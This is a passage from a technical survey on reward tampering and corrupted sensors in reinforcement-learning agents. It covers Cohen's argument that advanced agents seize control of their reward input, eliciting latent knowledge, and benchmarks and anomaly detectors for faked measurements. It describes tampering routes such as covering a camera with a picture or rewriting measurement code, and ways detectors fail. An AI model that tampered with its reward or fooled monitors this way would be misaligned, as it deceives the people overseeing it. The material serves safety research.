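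The scoring of the touch sensor also assumed that the agent knew the sensor's accuracy. If it doesn't, it can compare three sensors that err independently and work out each one's accuracy from their pattern of agreement. But three mostly correct sensors produce the same pattern as three mostly wrong ones with "diamond" and "no diamond" swapped, so the agent also needs at least one case where it already knows the answer to tell which kind it has.

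An experiment can also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent that operates machinery inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal inside but makes the machinery wreck whatever the agent has made. To end up with any paperclips, the agent must leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier tests. Her definition also fits poorly with a robot bodyguard that must sacrifice itself to stop a bullet, because the robot won't later observe anything that depends on whether the person lived.

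### When the evidence itself may be corrupt

In Kosoy's example, the agent has no evidence about its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose evidence may be false. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the observed reward. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor.

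"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption function could be anything, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is real and the cake reward is false.

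The designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can never get trapped, and that many states have a high true reward. They then consider what is essentially an agent with a belief-based reward, which uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. Even under these generous assumptions, its regret in some environments averages 1 − 1/(number of states) per step, which is 0.96 out of a possible 1 when there are 25 states.

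An agent that treats the signal as evidence can still fail because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt. It settles on the reading that it thinks best indicates a high true reward, and in the worst case, the state with that reading is corrupt. The theorem shows that treating the signal as evidence isn't enough by itself, though it is about the worst case and doesn't show that such agents usually fail.

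Richer data can resolve doubt about whether the observed rewards are true. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the state is corrupt, meaning its observed reward is wrong, the agent has no other observation to check it against. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues let the agent also learn about a state's reward from other states. Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. If the agent can see only the local reward and reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it can check both rewards from both states and gets (0, 1) each time, only (0, 1) is possible, since any other answer would make both states corrupt.

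In general, the agent's average regret falls to zero if it can learn about every state either from a state that the designer has made safe or from more than 2q different states. If at most two viewpoints can be wrong (q = 2), any five include at least three accurate ones, so the majority is right. Stories about human life could provide enough viewpoints, and so could careful human evaluations made back in the laboratory. Learning from a person's actions may not, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) later adapted this approach to human approval, again having the agent collect feedback separately from its actions, and tested it in 3D environments where tampering is possible.

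The majority vote depends on the limit q, and tampering can violate that limit. In the gridworld where the agent puts fake diamonds on its camera lens, the fakes move with the camera. Every later view is corrupt, so the views will agree but all be wrong. Several cameras in fixed places would work better, as long as no single action affects most of them.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more pessimistic argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes can never separate the message about the goal from what the message refers to. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the display,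 and the agent receives the number as its reward.

The agent's past rewards fit two theories equally well, which Cohen calls the distal and proximal models in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the distal model, reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will match the paper, which rules out the distal model, and the agent will then try to control what the camera records.

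The designer can't easily correct this. One of the interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that she would have to send this message somehow, perhaps by pressing a button. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which would fit the new data as well as the intended lesson does. Cohen thought that many such complications might make the proximal model so unwieldy that the agent would never consider it, and said he'd like someone to investigate this.

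The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them lead to tampering:

- The agent forms theories about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of an experiment.
- It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.
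- It can test the two models cheaply.

The remaining two assumptions imply that tampering would be catastrophic. One is that an agent with enough options can probably achieve anything theoretically possible, and the other is that an advanced agent will beat a weaker one in any game it can win. Such an agent would take control of the world's resources to stop anyone from ever interfering with its camera.

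Cohen names exceptions, such as a chess program, which will probably never consider the proximal model because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess. Another is an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, for which experimenting is not worthwhile. Even so, he puts the chance at only 10 per cent that every dangerously advanced agent built without special care would violate at least one of his assumptions, and he describes his estimates as optimistic.

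The best-known objection is Alex Turner's claim that reward is not what a trained agent aims for. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the resulting agent may want something else. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must learn what raises the score in each new game, so it has to treat the score as evidence about what to do. This is a convincing argument that a capable agent will learn where its score comes from. But it doesn't show that the agent would count a forged score as success, because a player can want a high score and have no interest in one obtained by cheating.

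Belief-based rewards avoid part of Cohen's argument because the designer supplies the reward function R(s). The agent doesn't have to guess its goal from a signal, and the camera image is only evidence about the state s. Cohen rejects the solution that Everitt and colleagues propose for observation tampering because it requires a known environment, and nobody can write a perfect model of the world by hand. But the solution doesn't need a handwritten model. Hibbard's agent learns its own, and the designer has to identify only the relevant variable inside it. However, if she identifies it from examples in which the camera was always accurate, those examples fit "a diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" equally well, which is the same ambiguity Cohen describes.

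### Testing the sensors

If an experiment can settle how a sensor works, the agent has to decide whether it would gain more from the answer than it would lose by running the experiment. A perfect test of the tile would remove the regret of 0.045 per episode. If running the test meant giving up one diamond, the agent would need 23 episodes to make up for that loss. An agent that plans for only ten episodes would skip the test and keep using the tile, whether or not the tile works.

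Researchers have studied this trade-off in monitored Markov decision processes, in which a "monitor" determines whether the agent sees its reward. In a simple example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch the monitor on, for a penalty. The best long-run policy is to leave the monitor off and collect the reward without seeing it, but the agent must first switch it on to learn where the reward is. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classifies these problems by what the agent can learn. A problem is solvable if a single policy is best for every reward function that fits the evidence, and unsolvable otherwise. It is "hopeless" if any policy might be best, as when the agent never sees a reward.

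Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that handles both solvable and unsolvable cases. It encourages exploration by adding a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, and it assumes the lowest possible value for any reward the agent has never seen. That assumption alone would discourage the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see, so a separate part of the algorithm makes it look for them. They prove that the amount of experience the agent needs grows only polynomially, and in more than four dozen benchmarks the algorithm learned faster than earlier algorithms.

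One of their examples shows a drawback of this caution. An agent can go up to reach some gold, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it can never see, which is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, the agent permanently stops going left, even if the treasure is there.

Kazemipour and colleagues also assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it may hide a reward but never reports a false one. A tile that fakes a picture violates this assumption. An agent could use their method to decide when a touch reading is worth taking, but not whether to trust the reading.

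### Choosing a prior over kinds of tampering

The exact prior hardly matters when the evidence can settle whether a delivery is real. Each "no diamond" reading from the touch sensor divides the odds in favour of a real delivery by nine. An agent that initially gives the fake a probability of 0.05 prefers the push after one such reading. At 0.001 it needs three readings, and at one in a million it needs six. But no evidence can raise a prior of zero, so the designer should make the agent give a nonzero probability to every kind of tampering she can think of.

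When the evidence can't show which explanation is right, the agent's choice depends entirely on its prior. With only the camera, the agent uses the tile for ever if it gives the fake a probability below 0.1, and never uses it if the probability is higher. Making the agent more suspicious protects it from fakes but also leads it to reject new methods that work.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also plan without a prior over observation models by considering a set of them and picking the policy with the best worst-case result. If the set includes a model in which the tile is fake, stepping on the tile is worth 0 in the worst case and the push is worth 0.9, so the agent pushes. Checking with the touch sensor doesn't change this choice, because using the tile, touching once and pushing after a "no diamond" reading is worth 0.81 if the tile is fake. With more touches the value approaches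 0.9 but can't exceed it. The agent therefore never tries the tile, and if the tile works, the agent gives up a tenth of a diamond in every episode.

The designer also has to specify the set. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that robust planners usually assume this set is known in advance. Given a policy and a minimum acceptable performance, the paper's method instead computes how far the real observation probabilities can depart from the assumed ones before performance might fall below the minimum. One policy is to use the tile, touch once and push after a "no diamond" reading. Its expected reward is 0.855 + 0.14p, where p is the probability that the touch sensor is right. If the minimum is 0.95, the sensor's accuracy can fall from 90 to about 68 per cent. A designer can compare this margin with measurements of the real sensor without listing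 every way the sensor might fail.

Work on deliberately falsified sensors has so far mostly concerned outside attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains small drones to keep apart when someone may be feeding them false positions. It places the uncertainty in the observations rather than in the aircraft's movement, and computes the reward from the true positions. Designers can compute rewards this way whenever they have the true state during training, as in a simulator. Because the drones never gain from a false position, the method doesn't have to handle an agent that benefits from being deceived.

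Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose a less drastic form of caution called quantilisation. Their agent first explores, then picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some level δ, and stays there. If corrupt states are rare and good ones common, it will probably pick a good one. With one state in a thousand corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. They tested this in a gridworld with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A standard Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agent with δ = 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though this varied widely between runs. The agent gives up some expected reward for this protection, because it picks at random even when the best-looking option is genuine.

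### What the computation costs

All of these remedies add to a problem that is already hard. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* notes that finding the best policy for a POMDP is NP-hard over a fixed number of steps, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that the general problem is undecidable. Doubt about the sensors makes the POMDP larger. If each of ten sensors can be working, stuck or faked, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and an agent that tracked 1,000 states must now track about 59 million pairs of states and sensor combinations. Treating the sensors as independent reduces the work, but the agent would then miss an action that corrupts several of them together.

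A Bayes-adaptive POMDP also treats the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state. The agent counts how often each observation has occurred in each state, and it plans knowing that it will learn more from future observations. It therefore tests a sensor exactly when the expected benefit of the information outweighs the reward it gives up by testing, so it needs no separate rule for exploration. But the agent never sees the state, so it doesn't know which count to increase. With two possible states, there are over a million possible state sequences after 20 steps, each with its own set of counts. A program can reduce this number by merging sequences whose counts and current state match.

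Robust planning doesn't need the counts, but it has to find the worst observation model for every policy it considers. Kosoy warns that replacing the true reward with its expected value, as the belief-based reward does, makes the reward function more complex, which may slow down a general-purpose learning algorithm considerably.

In practice, agents approximate their beliefs, commonly by keeping a limited sample of possible states and sensor conditions and discarding those that fit the evidence badly. This tends to lose the unlikely explanations, which include most kinds of tampering. If a particular form of tampering has a prior probability of 0.001 and the agent draws 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains it. In that case, unless the agent later adds new samples, it will behave as if the prior were zero.

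## Finding the target inside a learned belief state

In the taped-camera example, the designer wrote down the states herself, so she could attach a reward to "the diamond is in the goal area". A learned belief state has no such labels. It may be several thousand numbers, and the designer has to find out which of them, if any, track the diamond.

### Matching a description to a variable

Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much of the agent's model the designer knows in advance. If she knows the whole model, she can define the utility function directly on its variables. If she knows part of it, she can define the utility function on that part and let the agent learn the rest. For example, she could supply a map of the room with a variable for the diamond's position, and let the agent learn what tape does to a lens. If the agent has to learn the whole model, she can only describe the variable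 she has in mind and leave the agent to match her description to a variable in its model later.

Hibbard's first delusion-box example belongs to the third case. The agent observes s and v, and its utility depends on the hidden variable r. The designer can't refer to "r" by name because a learned program won't necessarily use that name. She can instead describe it as the variable that the agent does not observe, because the correct program has exactly one such variable.

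This description could easily fail in a slightly different world. If there were a second hidden variable, the description would fit both, and if the sensor for s broke, it would fit s as well. The agent sees none of the three variables while the delusion box is on, so it has to do the matching with the box off.

A match can also be unique and still wrong. Suppose the agent learns a program that stores the opposite of r, with its other rules adjusted to compensate. This program predicts every observation as well as the true one, and its hidden variable fits the description. But an agent that used it would name the wrong value of r at every step and count each answer as a success. Hibbard's preference for short programs rules this out if the extra negations make the program longer, but ordinary neural network training has no such rule.

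Hibbard accepts that any description contains assumptions about the environment, so the method can't work in every possible environment. He expects it to work for agents that people build for the physical world, which designers know a lot about. With a neural network, the description is usually a set of labelled examples. The designer collects situations in which she knows where the diamond is and trains a probe on them, a small classifier that predicts the diamond's location from the network's internal numbers.

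### Targets that the model never learned

A probe can only find information that the network contains, and a model trained to predict observations may not learn facts that no observation reveals. Suppose the camera is the only sensor, and a glass copy looks exactly like the diamond on camera. A model that distinguishes the two makes the same predictions as one that doesn't, so training doesn't favour learning the difference. But if the training data include occasional scratch tests, the model has to track which object is in the goal area to predict the results.

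Training on reward doesn't reliably fill the gap. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured separately how much reward an agent earned and how well its network encoded the task's hidden state. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to the symbols it receives. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and gets a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, such as "even".

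Allchin knew each automaton and could therefore calculate the best achievable success rate and express the agent's reward as a fraction of it. Allchin then used a linear probe to predict the true state from the network's features. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

On parity, agents trained with a weak algorithm, A2C, reached 0.66 of the best achievable reward, about the same as random play, and the probe scored 0.01. A stronger algorithm, PPO, raised the reward to 0.80 and the probe score to 0.20. The same kind of network scores about 0.46 when trained directly to identify the state, so it can represent more of this information than it learned from the reward.

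Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 newly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep a running tally, as in parity. The probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the other 50.

Of the 106 automata with poor probe results, only 2 had agents that earned at least 0.85 of the best achievable reward, so a very high reward was some evidence that the network had learned the state. Low reward was less informative, because a designer who saw only the reward could not tell whether the network lacked the information or failed to use it. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, for example, agents earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward, but the probe scored 0.62.

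Allchin also tested how much the observations need to reveal by adding a channel to a five-state counter. The channel showed the true state with probability β and a random symbol otherwise, and the network had to predict it too. With β = 0, the channel was pure noise and the probe scored 0.14. With β = 0.1, the probe scored 0.47, and the agents earned 0.93 of the best achievable reward. When the network saw the channel but didn't have to predict it, the probe scored 0.38, so most of the improvement came from the observations themselves. This suggests that even an occasional scratch test could greatly help the model track the real diamond.

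These tasks are easier than tracking a diamond through an unreliable camera, because the symbols the agent has seen fully determine the hidden state. The network only has to calculate and remember it. Allchin points out that this differs from forming beliefs in a POMDP, where the agent must weigh uncertain evidence.

### A diamond or a picture of a diamond

A model may represent both "a diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond". If the designer trains her probe only on examples from an accurate camera, the probe may learn to read either one, which is the ambiguity Cohen describes.

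If the probe reads the wrong fact, a reward computed from the agent's beliefs works like an observation-based one. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera lens correctly believes that the camera will show a diamond, and it receives the full reward for that belief.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this the central example of a wider problem, which is how to train a model to report information it has about events that its sensors don't show. The paper describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper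 with the camera.

The predictor must have some information about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

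Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person would conclude. The two agree whenever a person would be right. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

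The difference matters once the agent can fool people. In the taped-camera example, the agent's belief after taping the lens is 0.2. A person who sees the diamond on camera and doesn't know about the tape would put the probability at about 0.83. A reward based on the human simulator would therefore be higher when the agent deceives people, even though the agent's own beliefs are correct.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case where it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the results. If this operator exploits one of a hundred possible software flaws, an observer may never think of it, so a reporter that copies the observer will answer wrongly and be penalised. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who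 checks all hundred flaws, would answer correctly. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

The builder can then use AI assistants to extend what people know, so that people can label more cases. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow. The builder next proposes searching directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model may not use familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people could not use it to label anything except the observations. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch.

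A method that fails in this game might still work in practice, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible failure. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they think it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor has already worked out.

### What feedback alone cannot settle

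Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, so rewarding correct answers might seem to be enough.

However, the agent may behave differently in situations it wasn't trained on. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set is right. An agent trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two policies earn the same reward in training, but they differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

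The theorem covers any training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in all the training situations. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of mistakes can be learned, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

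With a perfect evaluator, the theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that favour some capable agents over others, for example by inspecting their internal computations. But it assumes that the agent and the designer describe the world using the same variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch, which would make the problem harder.

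Even an honest answer in this sense gives less information than a belief-based reward needs. An agent answers "yes" whether it is 51 or 99 per cent sure the diamond is there. Rewarding "yes" would be a threshold reward, and an agent just above the threshold would have a reason to avoid looking, so the designer needs a reporter that gives probabilities.

### Attempts to detect faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first datasets for testing whether a model's internal information can expose tampering with several measurements at once. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples. In the untrusted ones, they may all be positive even though the outcome is bad, and the detector is trained without the true answers for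 these examples.

The dataset closest to the SmartVault consists of short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" run several commands. The program measures how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault. In one faked success, the protector rewrites the functions that report the shine and print the contents. The robber then removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains.

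Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn them into detectors of faked successes. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random faked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their simple baselines included training only on the trusted examples and hoping that the model would generalise. The other methods use more of the structure of the data:

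- One trains a probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradict each other, since these contain signs of partial tampering, and then looks for the same signs when all the measurements are positive.
- "Dirtiness probing" learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the assumption that faked successes will look the least like trusted ones.
- A third method removes the information "all measurements are positive" from the network's internal numbers before it trains a probe on the trusted examples.
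- "Exclusion fine-tuning" trains the model's overall prediction without the untrusted examples in which some measurement is negative, so that the model has less reason to link signs of tampering to that prediction.

| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents | All four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories about an AI with a profit target | GPT-4's forecasts of what three audits would find | The probe for signs of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
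| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | The probe for signs of tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its test cases | No method did clearly better than the baselines |

Roger and colleagues compared these results with a ceiling, the score of a probe trained on the true answers. They write that no method came close to this ceiling on the diamond programs, but their summary table shows four that did. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect, so the model could learn to tell real successes from faked ones, but no method without the true answers came close to it. Some probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5 because the feature they had learned indicated the opposite answer on the untrusted stories.

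The tampering in these datasets was scripted by people or written by GPT-4, and the detectors used models with at most 7 billion parameters. The probe for signs of tampering also relies on clumsy attempts, in which the measurements disagree. An agent that could fake every measurement every time would provide no such examples.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an approach that wouldn't require finding the diamond variable. The designer would first use situations without tampering to find the normal reason why a model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. In a new situation where the model makes that prediction, she would check whether the same reason still applies. If not, she would treat the case as suspicious, even if she didn't know what had happened. This could raise false alarms when the agent protects the diamond in a new way.

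The research group EleutherAI tested simple versions of this idea on "quirky" language models, trained to answer accurately when a prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. The detector is trained only on Alice's behaviour and must flag Bob's. Early results were strong, with an average AUROC of 0.95. With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, detection was much worse on tasks other than arithmetic, a result EleutherAI called discouraging.

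Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that a detector could do well on the original test merely by noticing that the name in the prompt wasn't Alice. When they used 16 names for each type of behaviour and kept the test names separate from those in the detector's training, detection became harder on almost every task. Their best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it needed unlabelled examples from the test situations. Average scores on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better ones.

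A designer could use a detector like this to withhold rewards that look suspicious. But the optimiser's curse applies to the detector too, so its average score overstates the protection it provides.

### When the model's concepts change

Even if the designer finds the right variable, further learning may change or remove it. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects that its model distinguishes. If the agent adopts a new ontology, a utility function that refers to the old one may no longer be well defined.

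De Blanc proposes a translation between the two models. It gives each new state s′ a probability of corresponding to each old state s, and chooses these probabilities so that both models predict similar results from the same actions. The value of a new state is then a weighted average:

new utility of s′ = Σₛ P(s | s′) × old utility of s.

Suppose the old model has only two states, "diamond inside the goal area", with utility 1, and "diamond outside", with utility 0. The new model adds a state in which the diamond lies across the boundary. If this state behaves half like one old state and half like the other, its utility is 0.5.

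The translation can still give a bad answer because it compares states only by how they behave. Suppose the new model learns to distinguish diamonds from glass copies. If the old model never predicted the result of a test that separates them, a glass copy in the goal area behaves just like the old "diamond inside" and gets a utility of 1. The designer wanted a diamond, but nothing in the old model records that preference.

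Everitt and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the agent's internal state and continuing to train it as that state changes. The designer could keep a set of recorded histories for which she knows the true answer and run them through each new version of the predictive model. If the two numbers in the belief state swapped places, a history that ended with the diamond in the goal area would receive a low reward, and she could refit the reward function before the agent acted on the wrong rewards.

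This check catches only changes that affect the recorded histories. If those histories all come from clear cameras, the retrained reward could switch from tracking "a diamond is there" to tracking "the camera shows a diamond" without any change in its score. New labels don't help if they come from people who see only the camera image. Training the agent on the output of a reward model or probe also creates training pressure on the network to change what that output measures.

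### Belief states written in words

If the model kept its beliefs in words, the designer could look for "the diamond is in the goal area" instead of training a probe. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system from a language model in *Textual Belief States for World Models*. It summarises the history of actions and observations as a list of facts, updates the list to account for the next action, and predicts the next observation from the updated list.

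The later stages have no access to the history. If they did, the model could produce the same meaningless summary every time and still predict perfectly from the history. Without that access, two histories that require different predictions need different summaries. Gao and colleagues call this restriction on access strict mediation and prove that, if the predictions are optimal, the summary must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the next observation.

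Text consists of separate words, so the system can't learn through the small continuous adjustments that work for numerical summaries. Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. For each history, the model writes several summaries, several updates of each summary and several predictions from each update. A prediction earns reward for getting the facts of the next observation right, and each summary or update gets the average reward of what follows from it.

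They tested the system on two text-based simulations, TextWorld and ScienceWorld, and scored the summaries by F1, which combines the share of stated facts that are correct with the share of relevant facts that the summary includes. On the most complex TextWorld observations, their largest model scored 0.53 with strict mediation and 0.43 when the prediction stage could also see the history. The two versions predicted observations about equally well, so measuring prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. A smaller model predicting nine steps ahead scored 0.21 with strict mediation and 0.11 without it.

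Strict mediation therefore improves the summaries, but even the best-scoring ones have many facts missing or wrong. The test also counts only facts needed to produce the next observation, so whether a diamond is real or glass would not count if both look the same. Gao and colleagues did not test whether an agent could plan with the summaries. They also restricted the vocabulary to terms from the simulators, and a designer would have no such vocabulary for the real world.

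The words in a readable summary may also not have their usual meanings. If the first stage wrote "open" for every closed door and the later stages reversed it, the predictions would be just as good. Gao and colleagues discourage this with an extra reward for agreement between the summary and the predicted observation. For an agent that can tamper, that reward could discourage accurate summaries. For example, "the diamond is outside, and a picture of it covers the lens" seems to conflict with an observation that shows a diamond in the goal area.

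A list of facts also leaves out how sure the agent is. A belief of 0.7 and a belief of 0.99 could both appear as "the diamond is in the goal area", so a reward based on that line would be the same for both. The designer could have the model write many summaries of the same history and count how often the line appears, but she would have to check that these frequencies match how often the diamond is there.

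## Training a network on a signal read from its own beliefs

An agent that follows Algorithm 7 uses its predictive model to make forecasts and its reward function to score them. Searching for a good plan changes neither the model nor the reward function. In an ordinary neural network, however, the same weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes) produce both the beliefs and the actions, so training that raises the reward can also change the beliefs that the reward depends on.

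### What training can change

Let θ stand for the weights and h for a history of actions and observations. The agent's behaviour leads to h with probability P_θ(h). The network turns h into an internal summary z_θ(h), and a read-out g, such as a probe, turns that summary into a reward. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σₕ P_θ(h) × g(z_θ(h)).

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that increases J. By the product rule, the effect of a small change in the weights, written ∇, has two parts:

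∇J = Σₕ ∇P_θ(h) × g(z_θ(h)) + Σₕ P_θ(h) × ∇g(z_θ(h)).

In the first part, the agent gets more reward because it reaches better histories, for example by pushing the diamond into the goal area. In the second, it gets more reward for the same histories because the network now summarises them differently.

Suppose the probe reads a single number x from the summary and computes 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If x is −1.39, the reward is 0.2. Training could add 3.58 to x in every situation, raising the reward to 0.9 without moving the diamond. The effect on the agent depends on the rest of the network. If the layers that choose the action also use x, the agent now acts as if the diamond were probably in place, so its belief has changed. If those layers learn to subtract the added 3.58, the agent acts as before, and only the link between its belief and the read-out has changed. In both cases the designer sees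 a reward of 0.9, as she might after a successful push.

Training can change a belief without any new evidence about the world. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that treat a claim as true, to make the model believe it. The paper requires the new belief to change how the model behaves, not just what it can recall. A designer could use the same test to tell a changed belief from a changed link.

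Reinforcement learning on language models usually follows only the first part of ∇J. The algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number, ignoring how the weights affected it, and makes the outputs that received it more likely. Training can still shift the model's beliefs, because they share weights with its actions and an update to the actions can change both. Beliefs can also shift through what the model writes, which becomes part of its history. If writing "the diamond is now in place" raises the read-out later, training makes the model more likely to write it, much as it would reinforce a memory edit in a model-free agent.

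### Keeping the beliefs out of reach of the reward

The designer can remove the second part of ∇J by feeding the agent's history to a frozen copy of the network and computing the reward from the copy's summary. Training never changes the copy's weights, so the agent can increase its reward only by reaching different histories. The read-out also stays valid because the copy keeps encoding its beliefs in the same way.

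This restores only part of the separation. The agent may still reach histories that the copy misjudges, and the optimiser's curse makes it likely to find them. The copy also stops learning once it is frozen. Suppose the agent later learns that a certain action puts a picture of a diamond over the lens. Its own belief stays at 0.2, but the copy has not learned this, so it interprets the picture as if the lens were clear and arrives at 0.83. Since the copy determines the reward, the agent is rewarded for a false observation that does not change its own belief, which a belief-based reward should prevent.

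Alternatively, she can split the network in two from the start. One part learns only to predict observations, the other learns only to choose actions, and she blocks the reward from adjusting the predictive part. That part can then keep learning about new kinds of tampering. But its encoding may drift, so she has to keep checking the read-out, and the agent's behaviour still determines which observations the predictive part learns from.

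The experiments of 2025 and 2026 read beliefs from the network in training, a frozen copy, or a program outside the network. Some test parts of the defence, but none tests all of it, because none gives the agent a sensor that it can corrupt.

### Rewards for a model's own confidence

The simplest of these experiments reward a language model for confidence in its own output. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 7,500 mathematics problems without giving them any answers. Each model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training made the ones with above-average "self-certainty" more likely. Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every possible next word the same probability, averaged over the solution.

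If the only possible words were "yes" and "no", and the model gave "yes" a probability of p, the score for that word would be −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). This is 0 at p = 0.5, and 0.51 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. Like the negative entropy, it rewards certainty in either direction.

Zhao and colleagues compared this reward with two others, one for correct answers and one for matching the model's most common answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that a 3-billion-parameter model solved.

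| Reward in training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Agreement with itself | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

On mathematics, both rewards that needed no answers did almost as well as the one that used them. A smaller model trained on its own confidence improved from 9 to 53 per cent on MATH500, but it produced repetitive nonsense at first, so some of that gain probably came from learning to follow the format.

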